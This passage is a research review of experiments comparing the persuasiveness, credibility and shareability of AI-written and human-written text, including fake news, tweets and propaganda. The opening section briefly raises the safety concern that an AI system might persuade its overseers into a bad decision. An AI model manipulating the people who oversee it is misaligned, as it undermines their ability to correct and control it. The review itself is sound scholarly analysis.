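# Is AI-written text more persuasive than human-written text? Replication and robustness of the evidence

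## The claim and the experiments that test it

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge quantities of human writing to generate text by predicting which words come next. Since 2019, researchers have been testing whether this text is more persuasive than text written by people. They mostly use survey experiments, in which paid participants read something or chat with someone, then answer questions. The results are relevant to concerns about propaganda, election campaigns and fraud, and to the AI safety concern that a system might persuade the people who oversee it to make a bad decision. Some experiments find that AI and human authors are equally persuasive, while others find a clear AI advantage. The findings differ partly because researchers measure persuasiveness in different ways.

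### Four claims

The claim that AI text is more persuasive can mean four things. The first is that readers believe it more, which researchers test with a credibility rating, a reader's judgement of how accurate or trustworthy the text is. The second is that readers share it more, which surveys usually record as a sharing intention, where readers say they would share the text, without any check that they do. The third is that it changes attitudes more, moving readers further towards agreeing with a stated position. The fourth is that it has more effect on what people do, such as whether they sign, donate, buy or vote.

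People sometimes share a claim without being persuaded by it. For example, someone might forward a message from a family group chat saying that coconut oil destroys coronaviruses and ask, "is this true?" In *No one is immune to misinformation*, a survey of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, 38% of respondents said they had shared claims they were unsure about to get a second opinion, and 37% because the claim seemed interesting.

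The coconut oil claim is one of 20 false COVID-19 statements that Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) showed to 988 Americans in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*. Participants rated each statement's accuracy and said whether they would share it. The correlation between the two answers was 0.162, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes the same disconnect in experiments on ordinary news headlines, where a headline's truth greatly affected how accurate people judged it to be but had very little effect on whether they would share it.

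An experiment that measures only whether readers trust a text can also miss its effect on their attitudes. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) gave Americans articles from real covert propaganda campaigns that journalists and researchers had traced to Russia or Iran. Only 38.7% of readers found the articles trustworthy, but 47.4% agreed with an article's main point, compared with 24.4% of people who had not read it.

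Changes in attitude are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to UK adults about real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition correlated at only 0.05 with the effect on signing it. Fifteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies also found no significant link. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, let participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbot more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), AI-written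 letters about the climate raised empathic engagement among American parents but did not consistently change their behaviour.

A result on one of the four claims is therefore weak evidence for the other three.

### The basic experiment

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran an early and fairly clean version of the standard design in late 2022. Their first study went like this:

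1. About 1,200 Americans rated their support for a smoking ban in public places on five questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers assigned each participant to a group at random.
3. Each participant read one text. The AI group read one of 50 messages from GPT-3, which the researchers had asked for about 200 words in favour of the ban. The human group read one of 50 messages by lay people, who had the same instructions and a chance at a $100 bonus for the most persuasive message. The control group read something irrelevant, such as a text on the history of skiing. (A further group read AI messages that other people had picked out as the best.)
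4. Everyone answered the five questions again.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the texts or from chance. The control group is needed because people answer a question a little differently the second time, whatever they have read in between. Asking people's views beforehand lets the researchers adjust for where each person started, which removes a lot of noise. With 50 messages on each side, the result depends less on any one unusually good or bad text.

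Compared with the control group, support for the ban rose by 3.62 points among readers of the AI messages and by 3.36 points among readers of the human ones.

Other researchers vary the design. Goldstein and colleagues did not ask respondents their opinion on a topic before they read about it. Each of the 8,221 respondents first gave opinions on four topics without reading anything, which supplied the control data, and then read articles on two other topics. In the persuasion experiment of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), nearly 8,000 readers each saw five paragraphs, one of them an off-topic control, and gave their opinion before and after each one.

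### The author and the label

The smoking-ban study is a source comparison, meaning that it varies who actually wrote the text. Most readers did not know that an AI was involved. In the follow-up study on gun control, 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it.

A label experiment varies only what readers are told about the author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used one GPT-4o message for each of four policies. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. All three groups saw the same wording, so any difference between them has to come from the label. The experiment cannot show whether AI writes more persuasively than people do, because it contains no human-written text.

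Some experiments vary who wrote a text and others vary who readers are told wrote it, and it is easy to cite one kind for the other's conclusion. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang) pooled 30 experiments on news "purportedly written by machines", so it addresses how audiences react to a machine byline. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang) has a title that closely matches the question here, but the AI communicators in its 121 experiments include virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, a much wider class than text from language models. An experiment that truthfully tells every reader who wrote the text varies author and label together, so it cannot separate their effects.

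Both kinds of experiment have been run with single messages, which people read once, and with conversations, in which the persuader can answer objections. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a label experiment that used conversations. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and believed they were talking either to a chatbot or to another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both cases.

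Testing persuasion in conversations rather than single messages also changes the human baseline that AI is compared with. Human writers in a single-message study could take time over their text, while those in a live chat have to type their replies as the other person waits.

### Persuading and persuading more

In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, 24.4% of the control group, who read nothing, agreed with the propaganda's main point. Agreement was 43.5% among people who read GPT-3's articles and 47.4% among those who read the original human propaganda. GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, 3.9 points less than the human propaganda did.

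An effect against a control group shows that a text persuades better than no relevant text, which competent arguments from anyone tend to do. If an AI message moves readers by 10 points, a human-written message on the same issue might have moved them by 5 or by 12. We can't tell without a comparison group that reads human-written messages.

Much of the best-known research does not compare AI with human persuaders. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. They used no human persuaders because they wanted to know what makes one AI more persuasive than another. The petition experiments also compare AI only with a control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the large number of studies showing that AI content can change opinions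 from the subset that compare AI with people. When Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched for direct comparisons, they screened 112 records and found seven usable studies. Some of the discarded records were theoretical essays or lacked the necessary statistics, but many had no valid human comparison.

Popular summaries tend to omit this distinction. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) treats three studies as one "clear trajectory": an experiment against expert human persuaders, a study that used the typical effect of political advertisements as its benchmark, and Hölbling's pooled comparison with humans. An advertisement is a much weaker benchmark than a person making the same case to the same reader.

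The gap between AI and humans is also harder to measure than the persuasive effect of either one, because it is usually smaller. In the smoking-ban study, the gap was 0.26 points in the AI's favour (95% confidence interval −1.60 to 2.12). With a margin of error that wide, a true AI advantage of 2 points would reach statistical significance only a little more than half the time. A finding of "no significant difference" in a study of this size therefore rules out a large gap but not a small one.

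### Percentage points and Hedges' g

Most effects in this field are reported in percentage points, but the term has two meanings. For Bai and colleagues, a point is one step on a 0 to 100 scale of support, averaged over all readers. In the propaganda experiment, it is one more reader in every hundred who agrees. An average shift of 4 points therefore cannot be compared directly with a 19-point rise in the share who agree, and the larger figure does not mean that the text was five times as persuasive.

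A difference in persuasion can also be reported as a percentage of another effect. In the "Levers" experiments, GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message. The message alone moved opinion about 7 points, so the same finding can be reported as "41% more persuasive".

To combine studies with different scales, researchers convert the results into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. Hedges' g is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation s, with a small correction J:

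g = J × (mean of AI group − mean of human group) / s

J equals 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. With 600 participants, J is 0.999, so it can be ignored in studies of this size.

A gap of 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points gives g = 2/25 = 0.08. That standard deviation is realistic. In *Information battleground*, an experiment on false headlines, the standard deviations of belief and sharing intention ranged from 23 to 29 points when rescaled to 0 to 100, which would put g between 0.07 and 0.09. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect. If g is 0.08 and the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the AI text is more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the human text about 52% of the time.

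A value of g can mislead because it depends on which standard deviation the gap is divided by. Changes in opinion vary less than opinions do, and if the changes have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, the same 2-point gap becomes a g of 0.16. Researchers can also use g to average results that are not alike. Hölbling and colleagues pooled attitudes, intentions and behaviour, measured on five-point scales, a 101-point scale and a yes-or-no outcome. A single pooled g can then blend several of the four claims and hide how much the studies differ.

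### The models tested

Every one of these experiments tested particular models, and the models changed quickly:

- **2019–2020:** GPT-2, from OpenAI. Kreps and colleagues, whose work *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reviews among the early experiments, used it to write news articles.
- **2021–2022:** GPT-3 in the propaganda experiment, then GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the policy messages of Bai and colleagues.
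- **2023–2024:** GPT-4 for the false COVID-19 statements and GPT-4o for the label experiment on policy messages.
- **2025:** Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, in the first large comparisons with humans in conversation. The "Levers" experiments went up to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3.
- **2026:** Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the petition experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others.

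Developers can withdraw a model in the middle of a research project. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used GPT-4.5 in its first experiment but GPT-5 in its second, because OpenAI had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5. Published evidence also always lags behind the newest systems. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, found it "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive the AI systems of September 2026 were, or even those of three months earlier.

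## Credibility: whether readers believe AI-written text more

The claim that readers believe AI-written text more is the simplest of the four to test, because readers can rate a text as soon as they finish it. In most of the experiments, they rated AI and human text about equally credible. In the rest, they found either AI text or human text more credible, and two of the clearest AI advantages were for text that was true.

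### Credibility and discernment

Researchers have asked readers different questions in different experiments: whether an article reads as if it came from a trustworthy source, whether a story is credible, whether a tweet is accurate, and whether a news report is biased, fair and objective. The same text could easily score high on one of these and low on another.

It also matters whether the text is true. Credibility is about how readily people accept what they read. Discernment is their ability to tell true texts from false ones:

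discernment = share of true texts judged accurate − share of false texts judged accurate

People who believe everything or nothing have a discernment of 0. Suppose that AI wording made people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any claim, true or false. Readers would then find AI text more credible than human text, but their discernment would be the same for both. Researchers who tested only false texts would miss the equal increase in belief for true ones, and might conclude that AI is especially good at deceiving people.

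Guessing who wrote a text is also a separate task from judging whether to believe it. A reader may not realize that a machine wrote an article and still think it is nonsense.

### Fake news from Grover and GPT-2

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a language model that writes a news article to match a given website, date, author and headline. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), as many as the largest GPT-2. Grover learned from 120 gigabytes of articles from news sites indexed by Google News.

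The researchers used Grover to rewrite both real news and articles from known propaganda sites. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then rated 100 real news articles, 100 human-written propaganda articles, and 100 Grover rewrites of each type. Three workers rated each article from 1 to 3.

Human-written propaganda scored 2.19 for overall trustworthiness and Grover's version scored 2.42, a statistically significant difference. For real news, Grover's articles scored lower than the journalists'. The abstract mentions only the propaganda result.

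Zellers and colleagues measured trustworthiness by asking raters, "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?" They acknowledge that this question emphasises style. Grover was trained on articles from thousands of news sites, so its rewriting may have made the propaganda sound more like ordinary news. Raters also judged that Grover's version matched its headline, date and author less well than the human propaganda did, scoring it 2.64 out of 3 compared with 2.85.

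Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, ran three experiments with GPT-2 in 2019, also on Mechanical Turk. In the first, about 1,500 people read either a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship or one of 11 GPT-2 versions. Each version opened with the first sentence or two of the real article, and GPT-2 wrote the rest. In the second, another 1,506 people read a story about migrants heading for the US border, either from HuffPost, the Associated Press or Fox News, or GPT-2's continuation of one of these. The story sometimes appeared under a warning that it might be misleading.

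Kreps and colleagues concluded that people were "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text". But their published questionnaires don't include a question about who or what wrote the story, so this conclusion must be based on how credible readers found it. In the second experiment, though, people who read news online every day marked the GPT-2 stories down more than other readers did. The stories had little effect on readers' policy views. Republicans supported a border wall and Democrats opposed it, whichever version they had read.

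GPT-2 often wrote gibberish, and one attempt at the North Korea story turned into a long passage about Easter cake, so the researchers discarded the least credible outputs. Their appendix gives examples of the errors they filtered out, including an imaginary congressional committee and the claim that "DPRK" is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father, but both errors also appear in the texts it lists as shown to participants. For the second experiment, two people ranked 20 outputs to find the best, yet the GPT-2 version of the Associated Press story from Tijuana ends with the president of Ukraine holding a meeting. If readers rated such texts much like real journalism, it may be partly because people doing paid surveys skim, and partly because every GPT-2 story began with text from real journalism.

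The third experiment used stories that had not been hand-picked. About 600 people each read a different GPT-2 story, after a simple program had removed advertising lines and unfinished endings. Ratings for the model with 355 million parameters were very different from those for the two larger models, but there was no detectable difference between the models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment included no human-written stories, so it only compares the models with each other.

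### GPT-3's true and false tweets

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, tested true texts as well as false ones, which makes it possible to measure discernment. They proceeded as follows:

1. They chose 11 topics that attract disinformation, such as climate change, the flat Earth, and vaccines and autism.
2. They asked GPT-3 for 10 true and 10 false tweets on each topic, with prompts such as "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real".
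3. They collected recent tweets by real users on the same topics through Twitter's search function.
4. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each tweet was true. From those they agreed on, they kept five true and five false tweets by each type of author for every topic, 220 in total.
5. In October and November 2022, they recruited participants through Facebook advertisements. Each of the 697 people in the final analysis saw one tweet per topic, judged whether it was accurate or misinformation, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it.

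Participants correctly identified 92% of the false human-written tweets and 89% of the false GPT-3 tweets as false. They correctly identified 72% of the true human-written tweets and 84% of the true GPT-3 tweets as true. The table gives these results as the share of tweets that participants judged accurate.

| | Human tweets | GPT-3 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| True tweets judged accurate | 72% | 84% |
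| False tweets judged accurate | 8% | 11% |
| Discernment | 64 points | 73 points |

Participants believed GPT-3's tweets more often than human tweets, by 12 percentage points when the tweets were true but only 3 when they were false. Half of the tweets by each type of author were true, so a perfect judge would have accepted 50%. Participants accepted about 48% of GPT-3's tweets, close to the 50%, but were too sceptical of the human tweets and accepted only 40%.

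Signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to answer "yes", gives a similar result. Its standard measure of that ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true tweets accepted, F is the share of false tweets accepted, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Calculated from the average scores, d′ is 1.99 for the human tweets and 2.22 for GPT-3's, so people were slightly better at telling true tweets from false ones when GPT-3 had written them.

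The title puts "dis" in brackets, which gives informing and disinforming equal weight. The paper's one-line summary does the same, saying that people judged both true and false tweets accurate more often when GPT-3 wrote them. Neither shows that the effect was four times as large for true tweets as for false ones. In the text, Spitale and colleagues call the effect for false tweets small, though they argue that small differences can matter when many messages are in circulation. A headline could also present the 3-point difference for false tweets, 11% against 8%, as "AI disinformation fools people over a third more often".

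It is uncertain whether the 3-point gap would hold up with other tweets. The P value of 0.003 accounts for chance in who took the survey, but not in which tweets were chosen to represent AI and human writing. Each cell of the experiment contained 55 tweets, so two false GPT-3 tweets that fooled everybody would be enough to create a gap of this size.

Readers struggled with true tweets by real users. They took 29 seconds on average to judge one, compared with 21 seconds for a true GPT-3 tweet of similar length. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's text is easier to read and understand. The prompt probably helped, because it asked GPT-3 to explain something. People on Twitter are often joking, replying or arguing, and have no reason to make their tweets easy for a stranger to classify out of context. The researchers note that they compared GPT-3 with random users, and suggest testing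 it against public health institutions.

Participants thought a human had written 63% of the human tweets and 63% of GPT-3's tweets, so there is no sign that recognising the AI affected these results.

The false GPT-3 tweets were also selected, because the survey used only tweets that matched their prompts. GPT-3 complied with 99 of 101 requests for accurate tweets but only 80 of 102 requests for false ones.

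### Articles for and against a hoax

Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, also used texts on both sides of a false claim. In June 2023, 1,601 people in Spain and the UK each read three short articles, one about each of three hoaxes:

- Electric cars emit harmful radiation.
- The Cambridge Dictionary changed its definitions of "man" and "woman", and the British government then changed its citizen register to match.
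- The COVID-19 vaccine created a new blood type.

There were eight versions of the article for each hoax. Each version supported the hoax, contradicted it or was neutral, and some also had a clickbait headline, a toxic phrase or expert data. ChatGPT wrote one set and people wrote another, for a total of 48 texts per country. Participants rated how much they believed each text on a scale from 1 to 7 (1 to 8 according to the abstract).

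According to the abstract, authorship had no significant effect on trust, but the paper's analyses are less clear-cut. Among articles with no clickbait and no toxic phrase, readers trusted ChatGPT's articles more than human-written ones by 0.35 points, a highly significant difference. Among articles with a toxic phrase, the gap was 0.71 points. By comparison, a clickbait headline reduced trust by 0.46 points. The gap between the two types of author was smallest for neutral articles. Only these articles had expert quotes, and authorship made no significant difference in the analysis of whether such quotes raise trust.

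By far the largest AI advantage was for vaccine articles with what Song and colleagues call a "contrary" stance. It would be easy to read this as "anti-vaccine", but these articles contradict the hoax, under headlines such as "The COVID-19 vaccine does not alter blood type". Adding up the coefficients of their statistical model gives the average trust in each type of vaccine article:

| Vaccine articles | Human-written | ChatGPT |
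|---|---|---|
| Supporting the hoax | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Contradicting the hoax | 3.8 | 5.1 |

Readers found ChatGPT's version of the hoax barely more believable than the human version, but they found its debunking much more believable. The gap between their ratings of the hoax and the debunking was therefore about 1.7 points when ChatGPT had written both, and about 0.6 points when people had. In the tweet experiment, GPT-3's advantage was also mostly in true text.

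But each country had only three debunking texts about the vaccine per author type, one of them toxic and another with a clickbait headline. A single clumsy human text could account for much of the gap. There was no similar gap for either of the other two hoaxes.

### Ordinary news

Before language models could write news articles, researchers compared human-written news with articles produced by software that filled in templates with football scores, company earnings or earthquake readings. Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, pooled 12 experiments on such articles, with 4,473 participants in total. On average, readers found automated and human-written news equally credible.

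That average mixes several types of experiment with conflicting results. Graefe and Bohlken report them as Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the small-sample correction:

- When readers saw either a human or an automated article with no byline, there was no difference in credibility (d = 0.0, with a standard error of 0.04).
- When readers saw the same article under different bylines, they rated the supposed human author as more credible (d = 0.5).
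- When readers saw different articles with truthful bylines, they rated the content of the automated ones as more credible (d = 0.6).

Only the comparison without bylines is a source comparison. *Algorithms in the newsroom?*, by Wölker and Powell, reports one of the 12 experiments. Its 300 European readers found the human and automated articles about equally credible, except in sports, where they found the automated reports more credible.

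Some of the meta-analysis's other figures are hard to believe. Among articles without bylines, it puts human-written news 3.8 standard deviations ahead on readability. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, that is almost the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. The meta-analysis may contain an error in converting the original results, such as using too small a standard deviation. Such an error would exaggerate a credibility gap, though, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of zero.

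Wang and Huang's later, larger meta-analysis found that readers rated text as slightly less credible when it had a machine byline. *Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026), a newer label experiment, found mostly equal ratings, though social media posts rated slightly higher under a human label.

*Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written news with news written by ChatGPT. The study used 10 articles on Swiss politics from the website of the country's public broadcaster. ChatGPT rewrote each article in full, and also wrote a new one from only the headline and opening summary. In May 2024, 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland each read excerpts of up to 150 words from two articles of the same type (original, rewritten or newly written), without knowing who had written them.

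Average credibility on a five-point scale was 3.39 for the journalists' articles, 3.37 for the rewrites and 3.38 for ChatGPT's own articles. After adjustment for readers' age, gender, education and politics, ChatGPT's own articles scored 0.01 points lower than the journalists', with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.13 to 0.11. This rules out a gap much larger than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The null result is one of the more informative in this area because it comes from 10 texts per group and has a fairly narrow margin of error.

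The study also shows that credibility ratings can have little to do with accuracy. When ChatGPT wrote an article from a headline and summary, without the rest of the reporting, it had to fill in the details itself. Readers could not check those details, and they rated the articles the same as the originals on bias, fairness and objectivity.

Unlabelled articles generated from templates had already matched journalists' articles on credibility, so better models would not necessarily score higher. Most people probably give a typical credibility score to an article on an unfamiliar topic if it reads like normal news. The results from 2026 give only indirect evidence. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) summarises its authors' own experiments, in which people did little better than chance at telling GPT-4's news from human news in certain styles. More suspicious readers were no more accurate. These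 experiments tested whether people could identify the author, and people who cannot do that may still believe one text more than the other.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) had simulated readers rate the believability of 2,778 claims. Even the most believable set of AI-generated misinformation averaged 2.94 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.13 for matched claims from fact-checks. The simulated readers also tended to find a claim less believable the more they suspected that an AI had written it. This part of the research used no human raters, so the result is best treated as a prediction to test on people.

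### Where the texts came from

The human baseline accounts for much of the disagreement between these experiments.

| Experiment | Human baseline | Which AI texts readers saw | More credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zellers and colleagues, propaganda | Propaganda websites | Grover's rewrites | AI |
| Zellers and colleagues, news | Reputable news sites | Grover's rewrites | Human |
| Kreps and colleagues, first two experiments | Professional news stories | The best of GPT-2's outputs | Little difference |
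| Spitale and colleagues | Random Twitter users | GPT-3 tweets that followed the prompt | AI, mainly when true |
| Song and colleagues | Articles written for the experiment | ChatGPT articles to the same specification | AI, mainly when debunking a vaccine hoax |
| Gilardi and colleagues | Public broadcaster's journalists | ChatGPT articles on the same stories | No difference |

AI text did best against text from propaganda sites and random Twitter users, who had not been asked to write something survey participants would find credible. Against professional journalists, it did equally well or worse. GPT-2 did equally well only with help from the researchers, who picked its best outputs and gave each one a real opening. On this evidence, current language models can write news that readers find as credible as a professional's, and clearer factual statements than the average social media user's.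 There is no good evidence that they are generally better than people at making false claims believable, and Bashardoust and colleagues found that readers believed AI-written fake news less than human-written fake news.

The experiments in the table differ in many other ways, including the model, the topic and the question that readers answered. Zellers and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the baseline, because they compared the same model, Grover, with two groups of human writers and asked the same questions about both. Grover's text scored higher than the propagandists' text but lower than the journalists'.

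## Sharing: whether people pass AI-written text on

Participants in Bashardoust and colleagues' study found AI-written fake news less believable than human-written fake news but were just as willing to share it. Belief and willingness to share can differ because people have many other reasons for sharing. *Why Do People Share Political Information and Misinformation Online?* (Perach, Joyner and colleagues, 2023) includes entertainment, expressing political views and attacking other people among the motives. *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media* (Buchanan, Perach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes people who share false claims deliberately from those who think the claims are true.

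People also share things without considering whether they are accurate. Asking them to rate each headline's accuracy just before asking whether they would share it makes them think about accuracy more than they normally would on social media. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, therefore left out several of their own earlier experiments that had asked the questions in this order.

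Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, avoided the problem in their first experiment by asking half of the participants only about accuracy and the other half only about sharing. On six-point scales, the first group rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, but the second group was 0.09 points more willing to share the false ones.

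Survey respondents simulated by language models do not reproduce this pattern well. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), the simulated respondents' willingness to share misinformation almost always rose with their belief in it. This link was much weaker in real people's answers.

### Do people share what they say they would?

Saying "I would share this" in a survey has no consequences, and no friends or followers see it. To find out whether these answers predict real behaviour, Mosleh and colleagues took 68 political headlines from a survey that asked 993 people on Mechanical Turk what they would share, and counted each headline's tweets and retweets from 2016 to early 2019. The proportion of participants willing to share a headline correlated at 0.47 with the logarithm of its Twitter shares (0.44 according to the abstract). On average, a headline had about ten times as many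 Twitter shares when that proportion was 17 percentage points higher.

A correlation of 0.47 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between headlines. It doesn't show that people who say they would share something actually do. It also doesn't show that rewording a text to raise sharing intentions would raise sharing on Twitter, which is the assumption behind using surveys to compare AI and human writing.

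*Concrete language enhances sharing of social media posts* describes a better test of that assumption. Posts with more concrete wording got more retweets and upvotes, and when people in an experiment chose which of two posts they would rather share, they tended to choose the more concrete one. None of the experiments on AI text below includes a check like this.

There is less evidence about individuals. In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, people said whether they would donate their social media data to research, and nine months later they received a real invitation. The correlation between their answers and whether they donated was 0.28. Donating personal data takes more effort and trust than reposting a headline, so the correlation may be stronger for sharing news.

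### GPT-4's fake news about COVID-19

Bashardoust and colleagues recruited 3,610 Americans through Lucid, an online survey platform, but only 1,185 completed the survey and passed the attention checks. The researchers then removed 193 people who admitted answering at random or searching the internet, and four who were under 18, which left 988.

Each participant saw 20 false statements in random order, 10 written by people and 10 by GPT-4. (The number of each is 10 in the paper's methods section but 20 in its introduction.) Six of the human statements came from the fact-checking websites Snopes and PolitiFact, and four from an earlier study. The researchers generated the GPT-4 statements with the prompt "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and put it in quotation marks." One human statement was "The second booster has 8 strains of HIV", and one of GPT-4's was that the virus spreads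 only in cold weather or low humidity. Participants did not know that the statements were false or that an AI had written some of them.

On an accuracy scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4's statements scored 19.67% lower on average than the human statements. Participants judged 49.6% of the human statements accurate, compared with 36.3% of GPT-4's. But they would share 11.59% of the human statements and 11.94% of GPT-4's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

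The figure of 19.67% is a relative difference, and it depends on the scale starting at 0. For example, an average of 1.6 is 20% lower than an average of 2.0. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the averages would be 2.6 and 3.0, and the first would be 13% lower. The gap of 13 percentage points in statements judged accurate is easier to interpret.

Despite this large difference in belief, there was almost no difference in sharing. People who had followed COVID-19 news closely were also slightly more willing to share the statements, but no more likely to believe them. Belief and sharing were weakly correlated partly because the sharing question was yes-or-no and almost nine in ten answers were "no", so the answers could not closely track a five-point belief rating. But asking about accuracy first should have brought the two answers closer together.

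The experiment compares different claims as well as different writers. The human claims had already attracted the attention of fact-checkers or researchers, while GPT-4 was asked to write something incorrect but not to make it convincing. Some participants had probably seen the human claims before. Familiarity tends to make a false claim seem truer, but Mosleh and colleagues cite experimental evidence that it makes people less willing to share a story. Familiarity may therefore have increased belief in the human claims while reducing the number of people willing to share them.

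### Other direct comparisons

Altay and Gilardi mainly studied AI labels, which slightly lowered accuracy ratings and sharing intentions. Their control group saw no labels, so its responses can be used to compare AI-written and human-written text. The researchers took 16 news stories, half of them false, and had ChatGPT write a headline and a one-sentence introduction from the full text of each. Participants saw either the human version or ChatGPT's version of a story. This is a better test of writing than the COVID-19 experiment because both versions covered the same story. Participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate, but their willingness to share did not differ significantly between versions.

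The largest experiment is Stefkovics and Gere (2026), *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*. In May and June 2025, about 27,000 people in 27 European countries each rated eight short news items about the Russo-Ukrainian war. People wrote four and GPT-4o wrote four, and two items in each set were false. Participants were willing to share 31% of the AI items and 29% of the human ones.

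GPT-4o expanded each headline into a short news item and also generated a picture for it, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of text. Stefkovics and Gere predicted that AI items would do worse on both belief and sharing. They report weak evidence for this, but the small differences they found were in the AI's favour.

The table puts the three experiments on a common scale. For Altay and Gilardi, it converts differences on six-point scales to a range of 0 to 100. For the other two, it shows differences in the percentage of items that people believed or would share. Positive numbers favour AI.

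| Experiment | AI items | Belief gap | Sharing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashardoust and colleagues | False statements by GPT-4 | −13.3 | +0.4 |
| Altay and Gilardi | ChatGPT headlines for existing stories | +4.6 | +0.8 |
| Stefkovics and Gere | GPT-4o news items with AI images | +3 | +2 |

The belief gaps differ in size and direction, but the sharing gaps are all small. One reason may be that sharing intentions are hard to shift. In the European survey, even real and fake news differed by only 0.18 points for sharing on a four-point scale, compared with 0.45 points for belief.

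A fourth experiment is close to a direct comparison. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* compares "CopyPasta", where many accounts post the same message word for word, with "AIPasta", where an AI rewords the message each time. Participants were slightly more willing to share the AI versions, by 0.083 points, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.075). A human could also have reworded the messages, so any advantage might come from variety rather than AI writing.

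Other experiments measure engagement but not sharing. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity appeals that looked like posts on X (formerly Twitter), with buttons for "Like", "Neutral" and "Dislike". In both experiments, GPT-4.5's appeals got more favourable reactions than human-written ones. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) summarises a 680-person experiment by Møller and colleagues in which AI tools increased engagement on social media but made the content seem lower-quality and less authentic.

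Three direct comparisons are a small basis for any conclusion, even if there are a few others. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, for example, also looks at people's willingness to share AI-written text. The three experiments used only about 40 AI items in total, all from OpenAI models released between 2022 and 2024. None of the researchers asked the model to write something that people would want to share. The results suggest that people in surveys are about as willing to share ordinary AI text as human text, but they provide little evidence about text optimised to spread.

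They also can't rule out a small difference. Based on the number of answers in the COVID-19 experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the sharing gap runs from roughly −0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Among the headlines that Mosleh and colleagues studied, one extra percentage point of willingness to share was associated with about 15% more shares on Twitter. If the same relationship held for AI and human text, a gap too small for the survey to detect could still mean noticeably more shares.

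### AI-generated misinformation on X

Researchers can measure actual sharing by counting reposts. Several have used Community Notes, a system on X in which users write notes correcting misleading posts. X displays a note once enough users with differing views rate it as helpful.

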